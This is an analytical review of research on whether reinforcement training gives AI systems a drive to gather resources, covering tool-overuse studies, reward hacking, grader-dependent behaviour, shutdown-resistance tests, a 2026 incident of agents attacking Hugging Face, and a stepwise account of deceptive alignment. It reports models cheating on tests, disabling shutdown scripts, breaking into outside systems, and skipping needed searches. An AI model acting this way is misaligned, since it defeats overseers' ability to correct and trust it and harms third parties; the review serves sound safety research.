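Long practice can make rats less sensitive to devaluation. Adams (1982) found that rats trained for 100 rewarded presses cut back once the food had lost its value, while rats trained for 500 changed much less. The reward schedule also affects sensitivity. On a *ratio schedule*, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast brings twice as much food. On an *interval schedule*, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster gains little. Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) found that rats trained on a ratio schedule responded to devaluation, while those trained on an interval schedule did not.

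One explanation involves *contingency*, which psychologists define as the difference an action makes to the chance of an outcome:

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

If food follows half of a rat's presses and never comes otherwise, the contingency is 0.5. If food is just as likely when the rat does nothing, the contingency is zero, even though food still follows half its presses. Contingency measures how much an action matters in one setting, but not whether it helps in some recognisable contexts and harms in others, which an agent needs to know to learn an exception. On an interval schedule, a rat that already presses steadily would notice little connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets, which may be why its pressing becomes a habit.

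A habit found this way might not survive correction. The rat still presses the lever after it stops wanting the food, but that food was always good during training. The test therefore resembles giving spare keys to an agent trained only in mazes where every key opened a chest. Both show how behaviour carries over to a new situation. To see whether reward would correct the habit, a researcher would have to let the rat keep receiving the unwanted food after pressing.

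Researchers have also had trouble producing such habits in people. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) reported that people who pressed buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with only one day's training cut back. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) ran five experiments designed to create habits, and longer training didn't make participants less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five. Pool and colleagues (2022) then ran a study across four laboratories, with the analysis planned in advance, and found no overall effect of the amount of training. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect of training might depend on how stressed people felt, but that possibility needs a separate test.

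These failures fit the view that people adjust when an outcome loses its value, at least in a simple task where they know what each button does. They don't show that people can't form habits, because even three days of pressing a button is very little practice compared with years of saving money or keeping options open, and the participants had nothing else to think about while deciding whether to press.

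## What do language models trained by reinforcement show?

In jays and adults, it is hard to tell how much of a habit came from the experiment and how much was there before. This is easier to tell in language models, because researchers can save a copy of a model before a stretch of training and give both versions the same test. Many models can also gather information they don't need, by searching the web or running code before they answer. Each of these *tool calls* takes time and money.

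### When calls are free

Zeng, You and colleagues define tool overuse in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) as calling a tool when the model could have found the answer without it, or when the call adds no information. They gave 16 models school mathematics problems and a Python interpreter. They counted a problem as easy for a model if it solved the problem without the interpreter in at least four of eight attempts.

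| | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem | Effect of the tool on accuracy, easy problems | Effect of the tool on accuracy, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 0.53 | 0.58 | −6.8 points | +29.6 points |
| Models trained by reward to use tools | 1.42 | 1.57 | −3.3 points | +10.8 points |
| Other open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | −14.5 points | +1.5 points |

The models called the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, although it helped only on the hard ones. Zeng and colleagues think the extra text from needless calls interfered with the models' reasoning. Some of the drop in scores on the easy problems is probably a statistical effect. A few problems were classed as easy only because the models got lucky on them, so a second round of attempts without the tool would also have scored lower.

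Training by reward made the habit stronger. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, its calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Under a reward that also counts cost, a call is worth making if

P(right with the tool) − P(right without it) > (λ/R) × extra cost of the call,

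where R is the reward for a right answer and λ is the weight on cost. If λ is 0, a gain of one in ten thousand is enough. Much of this overuse therefore isn't an exception, because it wastes computing time without lowering reward.

### Why calls rise on some tasks and fall on others

Training on final answers can also reduce tool use. *PRIOR* (2026) analyses idealised training on a single question and compares a model's accuracy with and without the tool. As the policy-gradient rule predicts, tool calls become more likely only if attempts that use the tool are more accurate than attempts that don't. A model can therefore get better at using a tool while using it less, if it is still more accurate without it.

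On visual tasks, models often make fewer tool calls as training proceeds. *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) reports that a model with image tools went from about 0.63 calls per problem to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps, and takes this as a sign that the model had become selective. But an average can't show that, because a model that hardly ever calls a tool makes few useless calls whether or not it is selective.

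*What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) separates the problems a model could solve without zooming in on the image from those it couldn't. After training without access to the zoom tool, one model called it much less on both kinds of problem, which is the only reason it made fewer harmful calls. Training with the tool reduced the harm and kept some of the benefit, which is better evidence of a conditional skill.

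*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports that tool use fell almost to zero in ordinary training while accuracy improved. A model trained without tools from the start ended up less accurate, so early tool calls had helped the first model learn even though it later made almost none. A bonus for calling tools kept usage high, but accuracy rose only modestly, to 59.9%.

A trained behavior can also persist after the reward that produced it is removed. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some models first went through a stage that rewarded tool use directly. All the models then trained on the same data, with the same reward for right answers. Models from the earlier stage continued to make 3 to 5 calls per problem, while those rewarded only for right answers made about one. However, the later stage didn't penalize calls, so it discouraged them only when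 they led to wrong answers.

### Charging for calls

Zeng and colleagues then took the models they had trained and continued the training with a small charge. A right answer earned 1 point minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer lost a point. A call was therefore worth making if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model gave these results:

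| | Calls, no charge | Calls, with charge | Accuracy, no charge | Accuracy, with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School problems | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |

The penalty on tool calls cut them by two thirds overall and by a larger share on school problems, where the model rarely needed help. With the penalty, the model called the tool about eight times as often on competition problems as on school problems, compared with two to four times without it. This looks like a conditional skill. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by little more than one problem out of 30, and a larger model became slightly more accurate on average.

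A penalty of 0.05 is tiny compared with the 2-point difference between a right and a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues trained with DAPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and this may be why such a small penalty had such a large effect. Testing this would require repeating the training without the division.

Other groups report similar savings but disagree about the effect on accuracy. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, reduced calls by up to 68.3% with comparable accuracy. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that the same method lowered accuracy by 14.2%, while its own method, which adjusts the penalty for calls to the difficulty of the problem, cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 6.6 points. But this comparison comes from a paper promoting a rival method, and it is unclear whether both methods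 had the same limit on calls.

Penalties can also fail in other ways. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that heavy penalties can make training unstable, and that a fixed limit on calls can cut off attempts at problems that need several steps. *CARE-PO* (2026) adds that a reward for efficiency can give every attempt in a group the same score, leaving GRPO with no training signal from that group.

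### When restraint becomes the habit

Searching for facts is closer to resource-gathering than running code is. In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering a question. *Search-R1*, an earlier method, rewards only correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way searched on every question, although it could answer 27.6% of them from memory.

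The researchers then trained smaller models, with 3 billion parameters, in several ways. One reward subtracted 0.05 from a right answer for each search. Their own method, AdaSearch, has two stages. The model first practises answering both with and without search. It then practises predicting whether its memory is enough, and the researchers check its prediction against how often it had actually answered the question from memory. The results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, were as follows:

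| | Right answers | Questions it could answer from memory: share where it skipped the search | Questions where it skipped the search: share it could answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1, no charge | 38.1% | About 0% | It almost never skipped |
| Charge of 0.05 per search | 33.2% | 76.8% | 36.1% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0% | 68.8% | 45.1% |

The model penalized for searching skipped most of the searches it didn't need, but it also skipped many it did need, and it lost nearly 5 points of accuracy. The penalty was too small to justify this, so skipping searches lowered the reward the model was trained on. On these tests, a model that always searched once per question would have averaged a reward of 0.381 × 0.95, or about 0.36 per question. The penalized model could average at most 0.33, even if none of its searches were penalized.

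Not searching had become a habit that reduced reward in some contexts, just as always searching can. One possible reason is that Lin and colleagues balanced the training questions for difficulty, so memory may have sufficed more often in training than in the tests. Another is that models have trouble identifying which questions they can answer from memory. If the cue that a search is needed is weak, a penalty for unnecessary searches will also discourage necessary ones, like an update to the shared weight in the two-weight model.

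AdaSearch deals with this by training the model to recognise the condition directly. A related method in *SAAS* (2026) compares attempts with and without search and penalises only the searches the model didn't need. It repeats the comparison during training, because the model may learn to answer questions it once had to look up. It also starts discouraging searches only after training the model to reason well, so that the model doesn't simply learn to avoid searching.

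### Does the restraint carry over?

Two of the seven test sets, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, contained questions unlike those used in training. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, Search-R1 answered 16.1% correctly, AdaSearch 14.4%, and the model penalized for searching 9.9%. The penalized model still limited its searches on new questions, but it also still searched too little.

In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues used preference training, which shows a model two answers to a problem and strengthens the better one. They used school problems and treated the answer with few tool calls as better. A model with 32 billion parameters then made 80% fewer calls on new school problems. On the two AIME tests, which were much harder than anything in this training, its calls fell by about 60% and 20%. It became more accurate on all three tests. So the model had learned more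 than a list of problems that don't need the tool, although all three tests were in mathematics. *PORTool* (2025) claims that comparing alternative tool calls made from the same point in a task produces a decision rule that works across different sets of tools and kinds of task.

*When History Lies* (2026) tested whether models could decide when to call a tool after a conversation that contained misleading information. Those trained without exceptions, only on examples where a call was right, made the correct call in about 88% of the cases that needed one, but held back in only 29% of the cases where they should have. Ordinary training on both kinds of example made models call too rarely. They made the correct call in 34% of the cases that needed one and held back in 98% of the cases where they should have. A method that used a teacher with reliable information about the conversation reached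 91% and 83%, respectively.

These models learned from example answers rather than reward, so the result is not evidence about exploration. But it is consistent with Gopher's pointless questions, and it shows that adding exceptions doesn't guarantee that a model will correctly distinguish them from other cases.

### Tying a behaviour to a prompt

Researchers have studied how far bad behaviour spreads beyond the context where a model learned it. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, also starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations.

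*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a way to limit the spread. While training a model on insecure code, the researchers gave it the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When they tested it without the instruction, it very rarely misbehaved. A model that had failed to learn the behaviour would also rarely misbehave, so they tried other prompts. "You are evil" brought the behaviour out easily, and both "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" brought it out to some degree.

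The model had learned a conditional behaviour, but its condition was slightly broader than the one in training. This is a form of the if-else compromise described for Kokotajlo's mixtures. Every training example contained the malicious instruction, so the model never saw a counterexample, yet it still behaved well by default. The agents that never encountered spare keys in training did not limit their habit in this way. The language model probably differed because it already understood the word "evil". Once an instruction makes bad behaviour likely, training has less to change in the weights that operate without it.

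### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means earning reward by cheating, for example by altering the tests meant to check a program. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained on the company's real coding environments. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models first read invented documents describing possible hacks. After learning to hack, they misbehaved in all of the study's evaluations, including tests of sabotage and of cooperation with malicious people. Three measures helped: preventing the hacks, giving the models varied safety training, and inoculation prompting.

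Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, without the invented documents, using only reward in a wide range of coding environments that allowed cheating. Both models learned to cheat and also cheated in new environments, especially those that resembled the training. But they showed almost no misbehaviour on the six tests from the Anthropic study, except on one that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training.

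Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a slight preference for using them, not a general disposition. In one environment, the models could have earned more reward by searching the file system for the code that determined it. They exploited the code the few times they found it, but they often didn't search hard, although a strong drive for reward should have made them do so.

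One of the new environments came close to testing resource-gathering by offering a way to speed up a calculation with more processors than the model was supposed to have. GPT-OSS-120B cheated there increasingly as training went on, but mainly by doing long calculations before the timer started. The cheating was aimed at a faster result, and extra processors were only one way to get it.

Yudelson and Ivanov also tried the opposite of inoculation. Partway through training, they told a model never to cheat, while still rewarding it for cheating. Its rate of cheating fell briefly and then recovered. A prohibition in the prompt creates an exception only if the reward also changes. Here the instruction clearly marked a different context, but cheating earned the same reward there, so training taught the model to ignore the instruction.

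They caution that nearly all the environments involved software, that the training may have been too short, and that a small penalty for long answers may have discouraged exploration.

### Behaviour that depends on a grader

*Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model the size of the company's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked systems outside the exercise to obtain the answer key. The model never did this before the training.

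The trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to earn more by misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current task. The model took access and passwords when they would raise its score, which is how a conditional skill works, but it had too little regard for what the developers or anyone else had allowed.

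Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of dependence directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy uses the style than the second. It is large and positive if the model follows the graders' preference over the other authority's.

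The gap tended to grow during a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. When the documents set other authorities against each other without mentioning a grader, the gaps stayed small. Højmark and colleagues also tested the two models that learned to cheat in Yudelson and Ivanov's work. The version of GPT-OSS-120B that learned to cheat had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model, while Kimi K2.5's gap changed far less.

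This at least partly fits the argument that training favours goals closer to reward itself. A model that follows its beliefs about the grader can learn an exception from a single document, without being penalised. It would stop gathering resources if it believed the grader disliked this, and would gather them against its developers' wishes if it believed the grader liked it. On tests of honesty, late versions of o3 were much more sensitive than early ones to what they believed the grader rewarded.

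### Perfect outcomes, imperfect lessons

The reply to the argument for a drive assumes that reward acts on the right computations, but scoring outcomes correctly doesn't guarantee this. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout prompted a model to cheat on programming tests, kept only the honest solutions, and trained the model on those without the prompt, a method they call re-contextualization. The model then cheated more often, even on problems like those in its training.

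The final answers were honest, but the reasoning behind them sometimes wasn't. In a later count, ariana_azarbal and colleagues found that half of the reasoning texts mentioned a test case, 32% described passing the tests as an aim, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Training on these texts probably strengthened a way of thinking about the task that leads to cheating in other attempts.

The training set was small, and the model learned from examples rather than reward, but a similar problem could affect resource-gathering. Suppose a model considers an unnecessary search at length, decides against it and answers correctly. Because the reward alone doesn't distinguish between the decision not to search and the preoccupation with searching, training might strengthen either or both.

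### Resistance to shutdown

Staying switched on is useful for almost any task, so resistance to shutdown is a natural place to look for a drive. Palisade Research, a safety organisation, gave language models a series of simple problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would start a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

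*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. The rate varied greatly between models and depended on the wording of the prompt. The models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put their most important instructions there.

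Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's environment. According to their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. It stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions also reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. The strongest instruction told them that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

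*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It also argues that the tests probably show little about situations where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear.

If a model stops resisting shutdown when the wording changes, it has no standing drive to stay on. But training may still have taught it to finish tasks despite obstacles, and shutdown was an obstacle in these tests. A model that ignores even the clearest instruction may either give too much weight to finishing the task or value staying on. These explanations predict different behaviour once the task is complete, because a model that gives weight only to finishing the task would then have no reason to resist.

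Comparing released models can't show what reinforcement learning contributed either, because the models differ in many other ways. Anthropic avoided this problem by comparing its reward seeker with the earlier version of the same model, and found no sign of self-preservation.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 joined the attack. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how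 the evaluation's scorer worked.

The agents broke in to learn something that might help them score, which fits a skill used to raise the score better than a drive for access or computing power. A drive to gather information is harder to rule out, because the agents went to extraordinary lengths to learn how the scorer worked, even though knowing this might not raise their score. The evidence about their motives is also imperfect, because 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

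To tell a skill from a drive, we would need to observe the same agents when they have no score to raise. Partial evidence comes from a different model, which Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward. It carried out similar attacks in simulations of the 2026 incidents but behaved well in tests without a clear grader.

That pattern would also make such behaviour easy to miss. Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of the severe misalignment behind security incidents involving its own models. It has since added a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope. The model should stop, so the exercise directly tests whether it keeps seeking access it has no legitimate use for.

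## Can a drive survive the exceptions, or return by another route?

Even if training works as the reply expects, and the delivery robot no longer wastes a point on any errand it encounters, the robot could still have a drive to collect batteries. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues point out that training can reinforce a goal that doesn't correlate perfectly with reward. A policy might learn the goal that correlates best, "along with narrowly-scoped exceptions" for the relatively few cases where the correlation fails.

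### A drive with exceptions

Suppose training includes two kinds of exception, short errands and errands that begin with a long queue at the battery shelf. One robot learns to stop for a spare battery except when the errand is short or the queue is long. Another learns to stop when a spare will help more than the delay hurts. Both have zero regret in training, so reward doesn't favour either rule. Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model doesn't distinguish them either, because both rules produce the same behaviour in training.

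Now the company installs charging points along its long routes, and a spare battery becomes useless there.

| | Long errand | Short errand | Queue at the shelf | Long errand with charging points (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gather, with two exceptions" | Stops | Leaves | Leaves | Stops |
| "Gather when it pays" | Stops | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |

A wasted stop on the new routes doesn't prove that a robot has a drive, though. A robot has to estimate whether it needs to stop, and one that compares the length of the route with the charge in its battery will also stop, because its estimate leaves out the charging points. A better test would change something the estimate already uses. If engineers doubled the size of the robot's battery, a robot that makes this comparison would immediately stop less often, while a robot with a fixed list of exceptions would still stop before every errand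 that isn't on the list.

Plain "gather" is simpler than "gather when it helps", so simplicity favoured the drive until training ruled plain "gather" out. The drive now needs a list of exceptions, and each exception adds a condition, while the payoff rule needs one estimate and one comparison however many exceptions there are. The drive with its list is therefore likely to be simpler when there are one or two exceptions, and the payoff rule when there are dozens of different ones.

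If the network already estimates payoffs for some other purpose, the payoff rule requires very little extra, so the network could learn it rather than memorise the exceptions, even if there are only two. But a network may predict rewards without having the estimate this rule needs. PPO's critic is often a separate network, so the policy can't use its predictions. Even a shared prediction doesn't give the difference in payoff between setting off with a spare and without one. Language models can work out such differences in words, but the AdaSearch experiments suggest that they don't reliably identify when their memory is enough. A network that could use a general rule may still memorise its exceptions, as the large image classifiers did.

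The endnote's claim is most plausible for a system that meets a few familiar exceptions and has trouble estimating payoffs. It is less plausible for a system trained on thousands of kinds of tasks, where gathering resources fails for many different reasons.

If training continued after the charging points appeared, the robot would make some wasted stops and then learn this exception too. A key question for Ngo and colleagues is whether continued training corrects unwanted behaviour before that behaviour has done unacceptable harm or become hard to correct.

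### The same skill with a longer goal

Even a robot that gathers spare batteries only when they are useful has to judge when that is, and the judgment depends on its goal. If the goal is to deliver the parcel on board, a spare is useless on a short errand. If the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible over the next ten years, the same spare might be useful next week, so the robot has a reason to stop for it. Both robots have the same skill, and neither wants batteries for their own sake.

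An agent whose goals cover long periods or large parts of the world has much more use for survival, money and allies than an agent with a short task. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee. Resource-gathering that raises reward on many training tasks will probably also be useful after training, for roughly the same reasons, so a skill learned on short tasks would serve a long-range goal well.

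It might seem that training would correct the ten-year robot, since each stop on a short errand loses a point. It would, if the robot ignored the fact that it was in training. But suppose it has *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows what kind of system it is and how developers train it, and uses that knowledge when it chooses what to do. Then the following could happen:

1. The robot predicts that a wasted stop will lower its reward, and that training may then change its goal.
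2. It also predicts that developers are more likely to trust and deploy a robot with a high reward.
3. Both predictions give it a reason to drive straight off on short errands for now.
4. It earns full reward, and training reinforces whatever led to that choice, including the ten-year goal.
5. Once training ends, the robot no longer has a reason to hold back.

This is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system behaves as its developers want mainly because doing so serves some other goal. Ngo and colleagues compare two policies whose goal favours a different action from the one that earns reward. The short-sighted policy takes the action its goal favours, and training modifies it. The far-sighted policy keeps its goal by taking the rewarded action throughout training. The penalty in the exceptions therefore removes the short-sighted version but not the far-sighted one.

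An ordinary delivery robot couldn't reason like this, and the argument requires a system to have a long-range goal before it starts deceiving. Ngo and colleagues expect such goals to arise because developers will train systems on long tasks, and because a goal may be simpler to represent without a time limit. Until a system understands its training, ordinary training can still correct a long-range goal that makes it lose points.

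In the experiments they cite, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to behave well in training and badly when the date in the prompt indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived safety training. This shows that such conditional behaviour can last once it exists, but not that ordinary reward training would create it.

A system might also have different goals in different contexts, such as finishing a program in one and winning a negotiation in another. Resources and freedom of action would still help with most of those goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the power-seeking theorems to trained agents. They assume that the agent learns some goal compatible with its training rewards, and conclude that it will probably avoid shutdown in new situations.

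That assumption poorly describes what Langosco and colleagues' maze-running mice learned. A vast number of goals fit the rewards those mice received, including "find the cheese in training mazes, and go to the bottom left corner of any other maze". Most of these goals wouldn't lead a mouse to the top right corner of a new maze, yet the mice went there. What a network learns is evidently far from a random choice among compatible goals, so counting them can't give the probability that a real system will seek power.

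The narrower claim doesn't depend on that count. If resources help with most of a system's goals, it will gather them in most contexts without any drive to do so. Whether the gathering is dangerous depends on the goals.

### Are means friendlier than ends?

*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that gathering resources as a means is much safer than gathering them as an end. Its example is a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake. The baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done, but must not wreck the oven or smash the eggs while fetching cocoa powder. A goal pursued as a step towards something else has unstated limits, because pursuing it must not spoil the other steps.

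These limits are broader in a restaurant. A chef who wants the restaurant to succeed doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so it makes sense to save ingredients that any dish might need. It also makes sense to put the eggs back where other chefs can find them for their own dishes. A chef who cared only about the current cake might take all the clean plates and counter space, but one who bakes it for the restaurant's sake leaves some for colleagues and may even clear more space.

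This gives another way to tell a skill from a drive in the delivery robot. A robot that values batteries in themselves would empty the shelf, while one that fetches them for the company's sake would leave enough for the other robots. Experimenters could put two robots at one shelf and count the batteries each takes, even on long errands where both are right to stop for some.

But the chefs get along because they share an aim. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef devoted to the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. To extend the chefs' restraint to everyone, they suggest building an agent with no final goal, which would avoid interfering with the steps that most plans share. They expect such an agent to be predictable to others and open about what it is doing.

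A commenter replied that this agent would be easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries, black holes, computers and robots, and asked whether anyone else would get to spend the money in its pocket. A reply to the comment said the agent would build batteries only where this didn't interfere with other plans, and would make them easy for others to use, but called this a "hand-wavy mental picture". Wentworth and Lorell propose testing the idea by training a system to work alongside many copies of itself, but report no results.

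The restraint therefore depends on the goal the gathering serves. A robot that gathers for a task it shares with people has good reason to leave them what they need, but one with a ten-year goal of its own would avoid spoiling its own later steps, and those steps may have nothing to do with what people need.

### From many habits to one value

Training may also leave a system with many small, limited tendencies that the system later combines. Richard Ngo's *Value systematization* (2023) describes agents coming to treat their earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. His clearest human example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else, then come to care mainly about welfare and treat honesty or fairness as ways to promote it.

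Ngo suggests that an AI system might combine values such as curiosity, access to more tools and stockpiling resources into the value of "gaining power over the world". He expects the separate values to cause little trouble at first, because they would rarely affect behavior, and only when little was at stake by the standards of the system's better values. Once combined, they could outweigh those better values.

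How far a system shifts towards a single broad value depends on the pressure for simplicity, which favours the shift, and on what Ngo calls *conservatism*, a tendency to keep existing values and goals. Training itself could cause the shift, since neural networks tend towards simple solutions and developers often penalise large weights. The system's own reasoning about a conflict between its values in a new situation could also cause it, if training then builds the conclusion into the weights.

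"Collect batteries except on short errands" and "save money except when a bill is due" both simplify to gathering resources once their complicated exceptions are dropped. If an agent dropped the exceptions in the middle of training, its reward would fall and training would tend to correct it. Nothing would restore them if the agent dropped them after training, or if it still held back whenever gathering would lower its reward.

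But Ngo defines values as things an agent wants for their own sake, and strategies as things it drops once they stop being useful. He doubts that the two can be separated cleanly, but the distinction matters here. A robot that gathers batteries only when they help with its tasks has a strategy, so it has no value for batteries that could combine with its other values. If it simplified its habits, it might end up with a better general strategy, or a broader wish to do its tasks well. Value systematization could enlarge a small leftover drive, but it is much less clear how it would create one from pure skill.

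A commenter objected that an agent has no reason to make even the first kind of change. If it cares about three things, it may use a fourth as a shortcut, but it will keep checking that the shortcut serves the original three. Someone who loves Alice and Bob might work to improve the whole economy for their sake, without coming to love everyone in it. Ngo answered that original values are often too vague to settle conflicts, and that a broader idea can change what they mean. Before Darwin, people had a loose notion that animals suited their surroundings, and his theory replaced that notion instead of summarising it. Ngo's answer is more convincing for honesty than for batteries, because the robot learns in training quite precisely what a spare is worth on familiar errands, and that worth is vague only in situations unlike those in training.

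Ngo also describes the opposite process, *value concretization*. If a system values resources in general and then trains in settings where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money. The objecting commenter added that an agent might delete an urge that other considerations always outweigh, to save the effort of calculating it. If they outweighed it only in some cases, the agent could replace it with an urge active only in the others. For the robot, this would turn a faint general liking for batteries into something close to a conditional skill. Another commenter observed that expert chess players' rules become finer and gain more exceptions with practice, the reverse of merging.

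Ngo calls the whole idea very speculative. He expects early general-purpose AI to be more conservative than people, because human brains are more limited in size and data and so need to simplify more. His closest example in existing networks is *grokking*, in which a network seems to have stopped learning but, with continued training, later gets much better at new examples. The usual explanation is that it has found a simpler solution. This could support the reply, because a network that had memorised a list of exceptions to resource-gathering might, with enough further training, replace the list with "gather when it helps".

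### Does variety leave only the rewarded goal?

Ruthenis argues in *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* that sufficiently varied training pushes an agent towards the rewarded goal itself. A *wrapper-mind* is an agent that pursues one fixed goal above everything else. The argument takes the reply about short errands and applies it to every heuristic at once:

1. A fixed heuristic can do well in one environment, or in a few similar ones.
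2. If the environments are varied enough, every fixed heuristic, and every fixed combination of them, fails in at least one.
3. Training corrects the agent there, and corrects it more strongly the more the heuristic distracts it from the goal.
4. Only an agent that works out what the rewarded goal requires in each new environment avoids further correction.

A battery habit with no exceptions fails on short errands, and one with two exceptions still fails on routes with charging points. If training kept adding environments like these, only the goal "deliver the parcel" would lead to the right action in all of them.

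Ruthenis also argues that some training environments will offer very few resources, and an agent that overlooks something useful there will fail. Training would therefore also "instill a drive to take all such opportunities". On this account, variety in training environments removes gathering for its own sake but intensifies gathering for the sake of a goal. This is still a conditional skill in the sense used here, but the agent would use it very readily, which would be dangerous if the goal were badly chosen.

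In the comments, a critic replied that training can't distinguish an agent that wants the rewarded goal from a clever one that wants something correlated with it and plays along, as in deceptive alignment. The critic also worried that the argument was circular, because whenever an agent turned out to have some other goal, a defender could say that its training hadn't been varied enough. Even if enough variety would work in principle, it might take a trillion episodes, and a capable system could settle on its goals long before then. Keys and chests somewhat supports this worry, since its agents still gave keys too much priority when spare keys appeared in 1% of their mazes.

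Ruthenis accepted that real training would leave the agent with only a proxy for the rewarded goal. The revised argument is that if an agent lacks the memory to store a heuristic for every environment, training has to build something that produces new ones as needed, and will favour a version that produces heuristics useful for the rewarded goal. The critic answered that an agent could use the same mechanism for whatever it already wanted. Limited memory is also a reason to expect an agent to learn "gather when it's useful" instead of a long list of separate heuristics.

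Part of the exchange concerned a boat-racing game. Suppose the boat always makes a pointless loop before it races. When it wins, reward strengthens the loop along with the rest of its behavior, and the boat may never unlearn it. Ruthenis argued that training would still not make the loops more elaborate, and would improve them only by making them shorter and less of a hindrance to winning.

Resource-gathering differs from the loop because training improves an agent's gathering wherever gathering helps, which is in most contexts. If a drive to gather survived, the agent would already be very good at satisfying it.

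### How much harm can a small drive do?

The robot that values a spare battery at an extra half point loses only 0.3 points by stopping for one on a short errand, but this assumes that one battery is enough. If every further battery is worth another half point to it, the robot goes back to the shelf until nothing is left. With twenty batteries, at 0.3 points per stop, it loses 6 of its 10 points, and with an endless supply it never delivers the parcel. The drive is no stronger at each step than when one battery was enough, but the robot can satisfy it more times.

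*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result of this kind for reward functions. Its example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a *common state*, where it earns nothing and has a small probability ε of leaving at each step. When it leaves, it reaches an *instrumental goal*, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay or move to the *terminal goal*, which earns M points and sends it back to the common state.

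In one example, M is 20 and ε is 1/15. A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever averages −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the reward function that developers use mixes up the reward in a state with the state's *value*, which also counts the rewards that an optimal agent can expect later. In symbols, the mixture is (1 − β)r + βV, where r is the true reward, V is the value and β is the degree of confusion. The true reward and value here are:

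| State | True reward per step | Value compared with the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 16.8 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 18.9 |

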